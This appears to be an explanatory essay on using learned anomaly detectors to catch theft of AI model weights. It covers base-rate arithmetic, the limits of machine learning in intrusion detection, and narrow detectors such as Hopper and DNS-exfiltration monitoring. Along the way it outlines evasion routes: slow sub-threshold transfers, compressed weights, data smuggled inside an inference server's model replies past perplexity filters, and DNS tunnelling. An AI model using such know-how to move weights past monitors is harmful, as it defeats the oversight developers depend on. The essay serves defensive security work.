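# Machine-learning anomaly detection against the theft of AI model weights

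## What weight theft involves and how a learned detector raises an alarm

An AI model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts to make the model perform well. They are stored in a file, and whoever holds the file can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and sell access to the model's answers. Other developers publish theirs, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run these "open-weight" models on their own hardware and strip out the safeguards. Someone who steals a private model's file can do the same. The thief also avoids the cost of training the model, which can be high. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and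 nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Exfiltration means moving stolen data out of its owner's systems. Locks and permissions are meant to prevent it, but they sometimes fail, so many organisations also watch for it. Some use an anomaly detector, which is software that learns a baseline of normal activity and flags departures from it. Weights are unusual to guard this way because the file is so large. Sending it all at once should be conspicuous, but a patient thief can send it in small pieces.

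### The file and its copies

The file's size is roughly the number of parameters (the individual weights) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, the file is about 60 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. Rounding each parameter to half a byte would shrink the file to about 15 gigabytes but make the model somewhat worse.

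RAND estimated in 2024 that the strongest private models took up terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and expected them to grow. It considered their size an advantage to the defender because it makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". At two bytes per parameter, one terabyte holds 500 billion parameters. Stealing that much in a day takes a steady 12 megabytes per second. Over 200 days, it takes only 5 gigabytes a day, about the size of one high-definition film, from data centres that may send users hundreds of gigabytes daily. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes the thief's trade-off. Fast transfers are easier to notice, but a model leaked over months or years may have lost its value by the time the last piece arrives.

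A developer usually has several copies of the weights to guard. Training runs regularly save the unfinished model to large storage systems as checkpoints, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The finished model then goes to inference servers, which hold the weights and answer users' requests, and a popular service needs many of them. Developers rent much of this hardware, so cloud partners also hold copies. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", and a forgotten checkpoint may be an easier target than the production system.

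A thief can't memorize a terabyte of weights and has to copy them, which helps a defender because copying usually leaves some trace in a log. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how about building models, by contrast, is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

### Entry, reach and exit

An outside thief has to get in, reach a machine or account that can read the weights, and then move the file out. An employee may start at the second or third step. RAND's researchers catalogued 38 methods that could help at some point in this process, in nine categories ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-in. They counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief nearer to the weights, even if it could not complete the theft alone.

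Two incidents from late 2026 show the first two stages at companies that run AI models for customers. Fireworks AI suffered two break-ins in October. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that in the second, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, reached the machines through it, and ran an unauthorised job on them. In November, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, to run code on an inference server at NEAR AI, the kind of machine that holds weights. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and reached the chat histories of 18 AI agents, but mentions no theft of weights.

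Each stage leaves different evidence. Entry may show up as an odd login, and reach as an account opening files it has never opened before. The last stage shows up as egress (data leaving the network), but only if the thief's route crosses a monitored boundary.

### Who might try

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials, and grouped possible attackers into five categories by resources. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection needed against the matching category. Rinberg and colleagues summarize the levels as follows.

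| Level | Whom a system at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading cyber-capable institutions, in most of their standard operations |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions, in most of their top-priority operations |

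The claim is weaker in the last row, SL5, where Rinberg and colleagues write only that one "could plausibly" claim such protection. RAND's experts also agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones, partly because spying of this kind seldom becomes public. They did agree that insiders are a significant source of risk.

A criminal case from October 2026 suggests how ordinary an insider's activity can look. US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge concerns eavesdropping, not model weights. But according to a court filing described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, he had also looked up executives' travel to Saudi Arabia with an AI tool meant for employees. The tool's logs would show an employee using it, which is normal.

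### How a detector reaches an alarm

Suppose that a company wants to know whether any of its research machines is sending out more data than it should. A network device writes a log record for each connection, giving the time, the machine, the destination and the number of bytes. Individual records mean little, so software condenses them into features, which are numbers that describe activity over a period. This example needs only one feature, the number of gigabytes each machine sends outside the company per day.

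The detector then learns a baseline from past weeks. Say that one machine has sent 40 gigabytes a day on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 10 gigabytes. Each new day gets a score for how far it departs from that history:

score = (today's amount − average) ÷ standard deviation

A day with 100 gigabytes scores (100 − 40) ÷ 10 = 6. The security team has set a threshold, perhaps 4, and any score above it raises an alarm. An analyst then investigates and may find that a colleague had moved a dataset to a university partner, or may find no explanation. The transfer continues in the meantime unless the team has connected the detector to a system that blocks traffic. Commercial products combine many features and use more elaborate models of normal behavior, but the steps from record to analyst are much the same.

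A hand-written rule skips the learning. Rinberg and colleagues give a neat pair of examples from a related problem, that of a compromised inference server which sends weights out inside the model's own replies. The hand-written version searches each reply for suspicious surface patterns, such as long sequences of numbers. The learned version uses a language model trained on harmless replies and measures how surprising that model finds each new one. The measure, perplexity, comes from the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply of N tokens:

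perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of ln p )

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10; at one in a thousand, it is 1,000. The trained filter flags replies with unusually high perplexity. Someone writing a rule has to foresee what theft looks like, whereas the filter needs only examples of harmless traffic. It can therefore flag a trick that nobody foresaw, but it will also flag a harmless user who asks for something strange. Rinberg and colleagues think a capable attacker can get past both rules and trained filters.

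Learned detectors also differ in what they measure. The research machine above had a volumetric detector, which measures amounts such as bytes or connections per day. It would catch someone copying out a terabyte in a week, which adds more than 140 gigabytes a day. An extra 5 gigabytes a day adds only half a point to the score, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

A contextual detector checks whether a person or machine would normally use a given resource. Suppose a payroll account reads 2 gigabytes from the folder that holds checkpoints. The amount is unremarkable, but only twelve accounts have opened that folder in the past three months, all belonging to the training team, so the read gets a high score however small it is. The weakness of this method is that a new member of the training team, who has every reason to open the folder, can also get a high score.

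### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Any threshold produces two kinds of mistakes, which you can count by testing the detector on labelled data. In the invented test below, a team runs its detector on 10,100 account-days (one account's activity on one day), 100 of which contain a staged theft.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

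The detection rate is the share of real attacks that raise an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise one, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Each rate is calculated from its own row, so both are needed to judge a detector. A detector could reach a 100% detection rate by raising an alarm on every event, or a 0% false-alarm rate by never raising one.

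Lowering the threshold catches more thefts but also raises more false alarms. For example, the detector might catch 97 of the staged thefts but raise 500 false alarms instead of 100. The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed theft would do, how many alarms the analysts can read in a day, and the base rate, which is the share of all examined events that are real attacks. The base rate matters because it affects alarm precision, the share of alarms that point to a real attack. In the table, about one event in a hundred is a theft, which is far more than any company should expect.

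### The public record of stolen weights

As of late November 2026, no frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder stole its weights, but some models have leaked. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's language model, which leaked online in March 2023, and a model whose leak the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

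The closest thing to a confirmed weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which hosts models but does not build frontier ones. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports the company's statement that intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. In the Chinese trade press, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Anthropic also had a leak in March, but The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes nearly 3,000 internal documents exposed by a misconfigured publishing system and mentions no model file.

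Official complaints have mostly concerned distillation rather than weight theft. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, as Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) explains, and the weights never leave the owner's machines. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cyber-defence agency) accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), dated November 20, has a finding on capabilities extracted from American models but none under the heading of stolen weights.

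Around the end of September, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt to access their model weights illegally. Alper reported for Reuters (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*) that few cases of weight theft were known and that the companies had not immediately replied.

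I would not read much comfort into that silence.

RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions of that kind go undiscovered for years. The lack of a confirmed case of weight theft is therefore weak evidence of how often it happens. It also means that nobody outside the companies has real weight thefts to test a detector on, so the evidence on how well detectors work has to come from other kinds of intrusion and from staged attacks.

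### Four positions

People who have studied weight theft disagree about how far learned detection can be trusted to catch it. Sceptics hold that real attacks are so rare, and normal network activity so varied, that false alarms will far outnumber real ones. Others think this is true of whole corporate networks but much less true of weights, which are a small number of known files that few accounts have reason to touch. A third group would avoid having to judge what is normal by putting an egress cap, a fixed limit on how much data may leave per unit of time, around the machines that hold weights. Some also warn that a patient thief can keep each day's transfer within the normal variation in traffic, where a detector that counts bytes will miss it.

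## The case against learned intrusion detection: rare attacks and an open world

The sceptics draw on general research into intrusion detection. Stefan Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) that when attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is poorly suited to finding new attacks. Neither paper is about model weights, and some of their arguments are weaker when defenders are protecting one known kind of file.

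### Why most alarms can be false

In the previous section's invented test, the detector caught 90 of 100 staged thefts and raised 100 false alarms on 10,000 harmless account-days, so its alarm precision was 90 ÷ 190, or 47%. If only one account-day in a million were a theft, the same detector would still catch 90 of the 100 thefts in 100 million account-days, but it would raise about a million false alarms. Only about one alarm in 11,000 would be real, even though the detector's detection and false-alarm rates had not changed.

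The general formula follows from the same counting. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Among N events, N × b are attacks, and N × b × d of those raise an alarm. The other N × (1 − b) events are harmless, and N × (1 − b) × f of them raise an alarm too. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms makes N cancel out:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm. People often confuse the two because they forget about b, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because about 100 of the 9,999 healthy people also test positive.

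He then worked through the example of a small office with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed that its computers write a million audit records (log entries of what users and programs do) a day, and that the office faces two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. That makes 20 intrusive records in a million, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. He treated each group of ten records as one event, so the detector has to judge 100,000 events a day, two of them real intrusions. The table shows the formula's results for this office at five false-alarm rates.

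| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector catches every attack | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

The values change much more down a column than across a row. When attacks are rare, the ratio of real alarms to false ones is close to b × d ÷ f. Raising d from 70% to 100% improves that ratio by less than half, whereas f can vary by a factor of thousands between detectors. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's usefulness, and that his office needed a rate of 1 in 100,000 or lower.

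He based that threshold on how many false alarms a person will tolerate. The office has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Nobody had tested this on security staff, so he looked to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting a warning device well before half of its alarms are false. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, with 98% of alarms false, he expected that "no one will care" when one goes off.

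The longer journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared this requirement with published test results. The anomaly detectors in a 1993 study had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Several of the systems he plotted missed the target by a factor of ten to a thousand. A few came close, including the best entrant in a test run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. That system matched activity against known attack signatures. The other two were learned detectors that monitored the requests nine particular programs made to the operating system. Axelsson did not think this settled the matter, and wrote that proving such systems can never meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they can.

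### One theft a year

False alarms are a bigger problem for an AI developer than for the small office, because thefts of weights are much rarer than the office's two attacks a day. Suppose that the developer's detector examines a million traffic records a day, that one theft happens each year and shows up in one record, and that the false-alarm rate is one in a million, ten times better than Axelsson asked for. In a year the detector examines 365 million records and raises about 365 false alarms and, if it catches the theft, one real alarm. Its precision is 1 ÷ 366, or 0.27%. For two alarms in three to be real, as in the fourth row of the table, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 730 million.

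A million records a day is also a modest figure. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026), a paper on spotting attacks that flood industrial networks with traffic, measured a steady 340 flows per second on a test network (a flow is one exchange between two machines). That is 29 million flows a day, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million would mean 29 false alarms daily. The paper uses the same precision formula and warns that its test data contain far more attacks than a real industrial network would. On one dataset its combined model was 99.57% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.61% of harmless traffic, which at 340 flows per second means two false alarms every second. On another dataset the model made five such mistakes in 242,315 cases, a rate the paper rounds to zero, but at the same traffic level it would still raise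 about 600 false alarms a day.

Still, the ratio of 365 to 1 amounts to one false alarm a day, and a company that spent tens of millions of dollars training a model can afford to investigate that many. If each takes two hours, the year's false alarms take 730 hours, less than half of one analyst's working year. But Axelsson's point about people still applies, since an analyst who has closed 200 false alarms in a row may not look very hard at the next one.

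Counting the theft as a single record also understates the chance of detection. A terabyte that leaves in 5-gigabyte pieces over 200 days produces at least 200 records, each of which the detector could flag. If it had an independent 2% chance of catching each piece, it would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or 98%. But the chances are not independent, because each day's transfer looks much like the last, and a detector that misses one will probably miss the next. Repetition helps most when the pieces differ or the detector adds them up.

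Axelsson recognized this difficulty and called it the unit-of-analysis problem: how much data a detector should examine before one can say that it has missed an attack. He also accepted that his scenario fits some anomaly detection poorly, because an impostor who uses a stolen account for weeks will affect many more than ten records. He kept the scenario as a model of quick attacks by intruders the defender has had no chance to observe beforehand. A slow theft of model weights is more like the impostor's use of a stolen account than one of these quick attacks.

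Nobody knows the real base rate either. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022) note in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, a review of the field, that there are no reliable historical statistics on how often attacks occur in real networks, and that measuring this is still thought to be infeasible. The rate also varies by type of attack. Intruders scan for open ports so often that scanning is part of the internet's background traffic, while patient, targeted intrusions are rare. The figure of one attempted weight theft a year is a guess. If thieves try once in ten years, the developer gets 3,650 false alarms for each real one, and if they try every month, it gets about 30.

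The developer has more control over the number of events. Suppose it examines only reads of its weight files, and there are a thousand of these a day. A detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand then produces 365 false alarms a year, the same as the one-in-a-million detector did on all traffic. Examining a thousandth as many events reduces false alarms as much as improving the detector's false-alarm rate a thousandfold, and is probably much easier. The base-rate problem is therefore worst for a detector that has to monitor all traffic.

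By the same arithmetic, the absence of alarms is little reassurance. When one record in 365 million comes from a theft, almost every record that raises no alarm is harmless, even if the detector never catches anything.

### A job without examples

Axelsson's argument applies to any detector, learned or rule-based, while Sommer and Paxson's is specifically about learning. They asked why hardly anyone used anomaly detection to guard real networks when researchers had published so much on it. Part of that gap remains. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that rule-based systems still dominate in practice for detecting intrusions on individual machines, even though research has concentrated on anomaly detection and machine learning.

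IEEE, the engineering association, gave their paper a Test of Time award in 2020, and Sommer said that the challenges "remain largely the same today". The quotation comes from a company press release, IT Security Guru's *Corelight Co-founders Receive Prestigious IEEE Test of Time Award* (2020). Both men helped found Corelight, which sells network-monitoring equipment, so they had a commercial interest in how people choose to monitor networks.

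By 2010, machine learning had done well at tasks such as filtering spam, reading printed text and recommending products, where software sorts new cases into groups it already knows. A spam filter learns from thousands each of wanted and unwanted messages, and a new message usually resembles one group more than the other. This works in what Sommer and Paxson called a closed world, where the training examples cover the kinds of cases that will come up later.

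An intrusion detector meant to find new attacks has only examples of normal activity to learn from, so it has to look for outliers. But learning algorithms work best when looking for things similar to what they have seen, and they have not seen a new kind of attack. The detector would need a description of normal activity so complete that anything outside it is probably an attack. Rimmer and colleagues think it safest to assume that no model can describe all harmless behaviour. They also cite a study which found that attack traffic is on average further from the norm than harmless traffic, but that the two overlap strongly.

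Much of this difficulty goes away with weight theft, because even a defender who doesn't know how the thief will get in knows that the thief has to read the weights and move them somewhere. The defender can therefore describe in advance some of what a theft would look like. For example, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching the store of finished models for downloads much larger than routine requests need, and checking whether a user who reads a lot of data there then sends a similar amount to outside storage. The defender can also stage such thefts to give the software training examples of the second group.

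Theft is easier to detect where the weights are stored than at the edge of the network. In storage, the weights have a known location and name, but a thief can alter the file before sending it so that it looks like other data. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, find that weights can be compressed to far less than their original size, so a search for transfers of one particular size could miss them.

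### What mistakes cost and what an alarm means

Sommer and Paxson pointed out that neither kind of mistake is minor in intrusion detection. A false alarm uses up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. By contrast, a bad product recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, and a spam filter can be tuned to spare wanted messages because an unwanted one that gets through takes only a second or two of the reader's time.

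A missed attack is worse than usual when the target is model weights, because a company can change a stolen password, but a thief who has the weights has a working model that the owner cannot switch off or take back. This is a reason to lower the detector's threshold, which brings more false alarms, and equally a reason to pay for more analysts. On balance, the objection remains strong for a company that watches all its traffic, but is weaker for one that watches a few machines holding an asset worth tens of millions of dollars or more.

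False alarms do more damage if the company lets the detector stop transfers automatically. An analyst who wrongly suspects a colleague wastes an hour, but wrongly blocking a checkpoint on its way to another data centre may hold up a training run on thousands of chips. After a few such incidents, the engineers will ask someone to turn the blocking off.

An anomaly detector flags unusual activity, but the analyst needs to know whether that activity is malicious. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap. Closing the gap requires knowledge that the traffic does not contain. The answer may depend on the organisation's own rules, because file-sharing software that breaks the rules at a bank may be acceptable at a university. Rimmer and colleagues go further and treat it as common knowledge in the field that an anomaly on a network is most probably a false alert. New equipment, random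 noise or a change in what people do at work can all cause anomalies.

A developer can close much of this gap for its weights by deciding who may access them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for companies that want to withstand the most capable state attackers, lists the work that needs direct access: training, fine-tuning, running the model for users, and research into its internal workings. If an account that isn't used for any of this work reads a checkpoint, it breaks a rule, and an analyst doesn't have to decide whether the access was unusual. A learned detector is hardly necessary for this, because a list of permitted accounts and an alarm for all others are enough.

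The gap remains for people on the list, because a researcher who copies a checkpoint to run an experiment produces the same log entry as one who copies it to sell. A similar problem arises when a developer trains one model at several sites and has to send large amounts of model data between them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can be made secure enough against state attackers. Such a transfer may differ from a theft only in where the data ends up, so the alarm has to depend on the destination. That will not help if the destination is a company machine that an intruder already controls.

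### Changeable traffic and scarce test data

Sommer and Paxson noted that the volume of network traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications can vary widely within hours, even inside a single network. A detector with a narrow definition of normal will therefore raise alarms constantly, while one with a broad definition will miss attacks. Aggregating traffic over longer periods reduces this variation but delays detection.

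Normal behaviour also changes over months, which researchers call concept drift. Rimmer and colleagues report that the usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent data, but that nobody had yet thoroughly studied how well this works for network traffic.

Machines that only store or run weights should be much steadier than an office network, because they run few programs and few accounts log in to them. This part of the objection is therefore much weaker for weights than for a whole company. Research machines are less steady because AI developers keep starting new experiments and adding clusters, so last month's baseline may be a poor guide to this month. Thiergart and colleagues expect AI models to run some research experiments themselves, in confined environments away from the weights. That separation would help, because a baseline learned from human working habits would be of little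 use for software that works through the night.

Traffic at the network's edge still has its full variety. An inference server sends replies to whatever its users ask for, and a new product feature can change the size of those replies overnight.

Newer tools have not solved the problem. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites both Axelsson and Sommer and Paxson as reasons to move to detectors built on large language models, which can look up background information and reason about an event. But *HIDBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests such models on recorded activity from individual computers, found that their average precision fell from 0.839 to 0.237 on one pair of recordings from DARPA exercises and from 0.781 to 0.071 on another. The benchmark attributes this to noisier data and more ambiguous attacks in the later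 exercise. Precision also depends on the share of attacks in each recording, as the formula above shows, so worse judgement by the detectors may not account for the whole drop. Whatever the cause, a precision of 0.071 means that about 13 of every 14 alarms were false.

Learned detectors are also hard to test. Companies rarely share real traffic, because it contains private information, and the public datasets that researchers use instead have well-known flaws. Sommer and Paxson thought that devising a sound test could be harder than building the detector. Even a company that tests on its own traffic cannot be sure which records are harmless. According to Rimmer and colleagues, the consensus is that traffic from a live network is never free of attacks unless someone has cleaned it, often by hand.

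A developer guarding weights can partly make up for the rarity of real thefts by staging its own. It can place a dummy file of the right size among its models, have a trusted employee copy it out, and see whether an alarm goes off. If it does this often and in enough different ways, it gets a usable estimate of the detection rate for the kinds of theft it tested. The estimate doesn't cover thefts the developer didn't think of, so the open-world problem remains.

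The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, unless it is very low. Suppose that the true rate is f and the detector examines n harmless records. The chance that it raises no alarm is (1 − f)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−nf), which falls to 5% when n × f reaches 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer therefore needs about three million harmless records without an alarm. At a million records a day, that takes three days. In the earlier example, the rate had to be below one in 730 million for two alarms in three to be real. Showing that would take about 2.2 billion records, or six years, and longer in practice because false alarms tend to come in bursts. No company's traffic stays the same for that long, so a developer could never confirm that its detector had such a low rate.

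### An attacker who studies the detector

Most things that machine learning classifies, such as printed letters, do not change to avoid recognition. Intruders can adapt, as spammers do to spam filters. An intruder can try to look normal, for instance by keeping to the hours, programs and amounts of data that the detector is used to. Axelsson mentioned another weakness, that an attacker who is active while a detector learns its own baseline may cause it to learn the attack as normal behaviour.

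Sommer and Paxson were fairly relaxed only about the difficulty of evasion. They reasoned that defeating a particular organisation's detector takes time and skill, and that few attackers would go to the trouble because most break in wherever they find a weakness instead of choosing their victims with care. That is a sensible argument for many networks.

It does not carry over to the theft of valuable weights by a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues design their standard against operations comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, with years to spend and budgets of up to $1 billion. An attacker like that chooses a specific target, has the resources to find out what the target's detector misses, and can wait. Evasion is the only one of Sommer and Paxson's reasons for doubt that clearly gets stronger when the target is a frontier model, and knowing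 which file the thief wants does not weaken it.

Learned detectors do have the advantage of being harder for outsiders to study. Security companies sell the same attack signatures to many customers, and Axelsson observed that it is impossible to keep commercial signatures secret from would-be intruders, who can adjust their methods to avoid them. An outsider cannot buy a baseline learned from one company's own traffic, so they have to guess where the threshold lies, and a wrong guess may raise the alarm. An intruder who has been reading the company's logs for months has less to guess, and an employee who works on the detector already knows the threshold.

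## The case for learned detection on a narrow task

Sommer and Paxson's 2010 paper also advised people who wanted to use machine learning. Lecture slides from Stanford summarize the advice: understand the threat, keep the scope narrow, make mistakes less harmful, and work out why the detector catches what it does. Defenders of learned detection build on this. They accept that software can't learn what is normal for a whole company, but argue that it can learn what is normal for one kind of event in a regular environment. Paxson later helped build one of the better examples of this kind of detector.

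### Choosing what to look for

To narrow the task, the designer first asks what an intruder has to do, then which measurement that would change, and only then whether machine learning is the right tool. The slides contrast two detectors. One looks for network packets with unusual mixtures of bytes, but there is no obvious reason to expect attacks to contain different mixtures from ordinary traffic. The other measures the length of the text that visitors submit to a web application. An intruder who wants to overflow a buffer in the program's memory has to send code and padding, so the text will be unusually long.

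Weight theft offers measurements of this better kind, because every thief has to read the file and move it.

The slides also suggest adding up activity over an hour or a day and giving analysts enough context to settle each alarm quickly. Both steps reduce the burden of a false alarm without requiring a more sophisticated detector.

### Intruders moving between machines

Intruders usually start by taking over one employee's laptop, then log in from machine to machine until they reach the one that holds what they want, collecting other people's passwords or keys on the way. Security staff call this lateral movement. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector for it, tested on 784 million logins made over 15 months by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines in Dropbox's corporate network.

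They began by discarding most of these records. Windows networks log a "login" even for events such as print jobs, which don't give anyone control of another machine. Removing those left about 19.5 million logins. Another 16 million came from some 30 automated connections, such as servers copying files to one another. Dropbox's security team checked the list of these connections before the software ignored them. About 4,100 logins remained on a typical day.

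Even in this cleaned-up data, unfamiliar logins were common, because people went on call for their team, came back from long holidays or used a service they rarely needed. Raising an alarm for every login without a recent precedent would have produced more than 1,600 alarms a month.

Ho and colleagues therefore looked for two steps that an intruder usually has to take, switching to someone else's credentials and then reaching a machine that the first victim could not. Suppose an intruder on Alice's laptop logs in to a server as Alice, finds Bob's credentials there, and uses them to enter a third machine. The software links logins within 24 hours of each other into a path and traces this one back to Alice.

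If the switch of credentials is certain, a plain rule takes over. It raises an alarm when the path reaches any machine that Alice has not used in the past 30 days. Often the switch is uncertain, because Bob may have logged in to the same server that morning and made the last login himself. Hopper uses anomaly scoring only for these ambiguous paths. It takes three measurements: how rare the rarest login before the possible switch is, how rare the rarest login from the switch onwards is, and on how many days anyone had connected the first machine to the last. For each measurement, it finds the share of past paths that look less suspicious, and then it multiplies the shares:

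score = share₁ × share₂ × share₃

A path that is rarer than 99% of past paths on all three measurements scores 0.99³, or 0.97. Dropbox's analysts had a limit of five alarms a day, so the software raised an alarm if a path would have ranked among the 150 most suspicious of the past 30 days.

Dropbox knew of no real lateral movement in its data. Its red team, staff who stage attacks to test defences, carried out one attack, and the researchers simulated 326 more, starting from 50 randomly chosen employees. Hopper caught 309 of the 327 attacks (94.5%), including the red team's. It raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, about nine a day. On the same data, an older detector that scored every login raised 27,927 false alarms when set to catch as many attacks. When limited to about as many false alarms as Hopper, it caught 156 attacks.

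That comparison is good evidence for narrowing the question, since the data were the same. The 94.5% detection rate is weaker evidence of how Hopper would perform against real intruders, because the researchers programmed their simulated intruders to collect other people's credentials, which is the behaviour Hopper looks for.

The narrow question gave the analysts a manageable workload, but precision would still be low. Nine false alarms a day is about 3,300 a year, so if Dropbox had one real intrusion a year, nearly every alarm would be false.

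A developer guarding weights could narrow the question further, to paths that end at a machine holding weights. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest giving higher scores to paths that reach sensitive machines. Their simulations support the idea, since for 37 of the 50 employees used as starting points, an intruder either had no route to a high-value server or had to make at least one rare login to reach one.

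Hopper detects only movement that produces a login record, so it may miss an intruder who gets into the next machine through a software flaw. It can also miss an employee who already has access to the weights, because that person never needs to switch credentials. Google built a different kind of system, Facade, to look for misuse by insiders.

### Data leaving the network

Other researchers have also worked on narrow tasks in detecting data that leaves a network. Computers look up the addresses of websites through the Domain Name System, or DNS, and companies usually allow these lookups because little works without them. Some malware hides stolen data in the names it looks up, a few characters at a time. In *Detection of Malicious and Low Throughput Data Exfiltration Over the DNS Protocol*, Nadler, Aminov and Shabtai (2017) tried to detect this even when the data left slowly.

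The researchers used a week of lookups, averaging 35 million an hour, from at least 100,000 users of Akamai, which runs servers that answer them. Once an hour, their software evaluated each registered domain, such as example.com, rather than each user or lookup, using the previous six hours of traffic. It measured six features, including the length of the names, how random their letters looked, and how seldom a name was repeated. A domain that receives stolen data tends to get lookups for long, random names that never repeat. The researchers trained the software on one day of traffic that they presumed clean, with a threshold that would flag about two domains in 100,000.

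The researchers then injected traffic imitating two pieces of malware and two tools that send ordinary internet traffic through DNS. The detector caught all four, including both pieces of malware within the first hour. Two earlier methods caught the tools but missed the malware. Nadler and colleagues acknowledge that four test cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Over six days the software wrongly flagged 18 domains, and after the first two days it wrongly flagged at most one new domain a day. Twelve belonged to security services, such as antivirus products, that send data through DNS on purpose. An expert can put these on a list of permitted domains, and the software then blocks any new domain it flags. The method assumes that each thief uses a domain registered for the purpose. If a thief took over a legitimate domain, blocking it would also block harmless lookups.

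The size of the weights helps the defender a great deal here. To save computing time, the software ignored any domain with fewer than ten distinct names in six hours, so a thief could send about 2.5 kilobytes every six hours unwatched. At that rate, sending a terabyte would take more than 250,000 years. One piece of malware in the test, which criminals had used to steal 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot, made three lookups a second. Even if every lookup carried the maximum of 255 bytes, sending a terabyte would take about 41 years, though a 15-gigabyte model would take less than eight months.

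*Information-Based Heavy Hitters for Real-Time DNS Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention* (2023) presents a newer method that works in real time, because detectors that analyse logs afterwards let a lot of data out before they catch the theft. That delay matters much less for weights than for passwords and card numbers, since an hour of lookups at the malware's rate carries under 3 megabytes.

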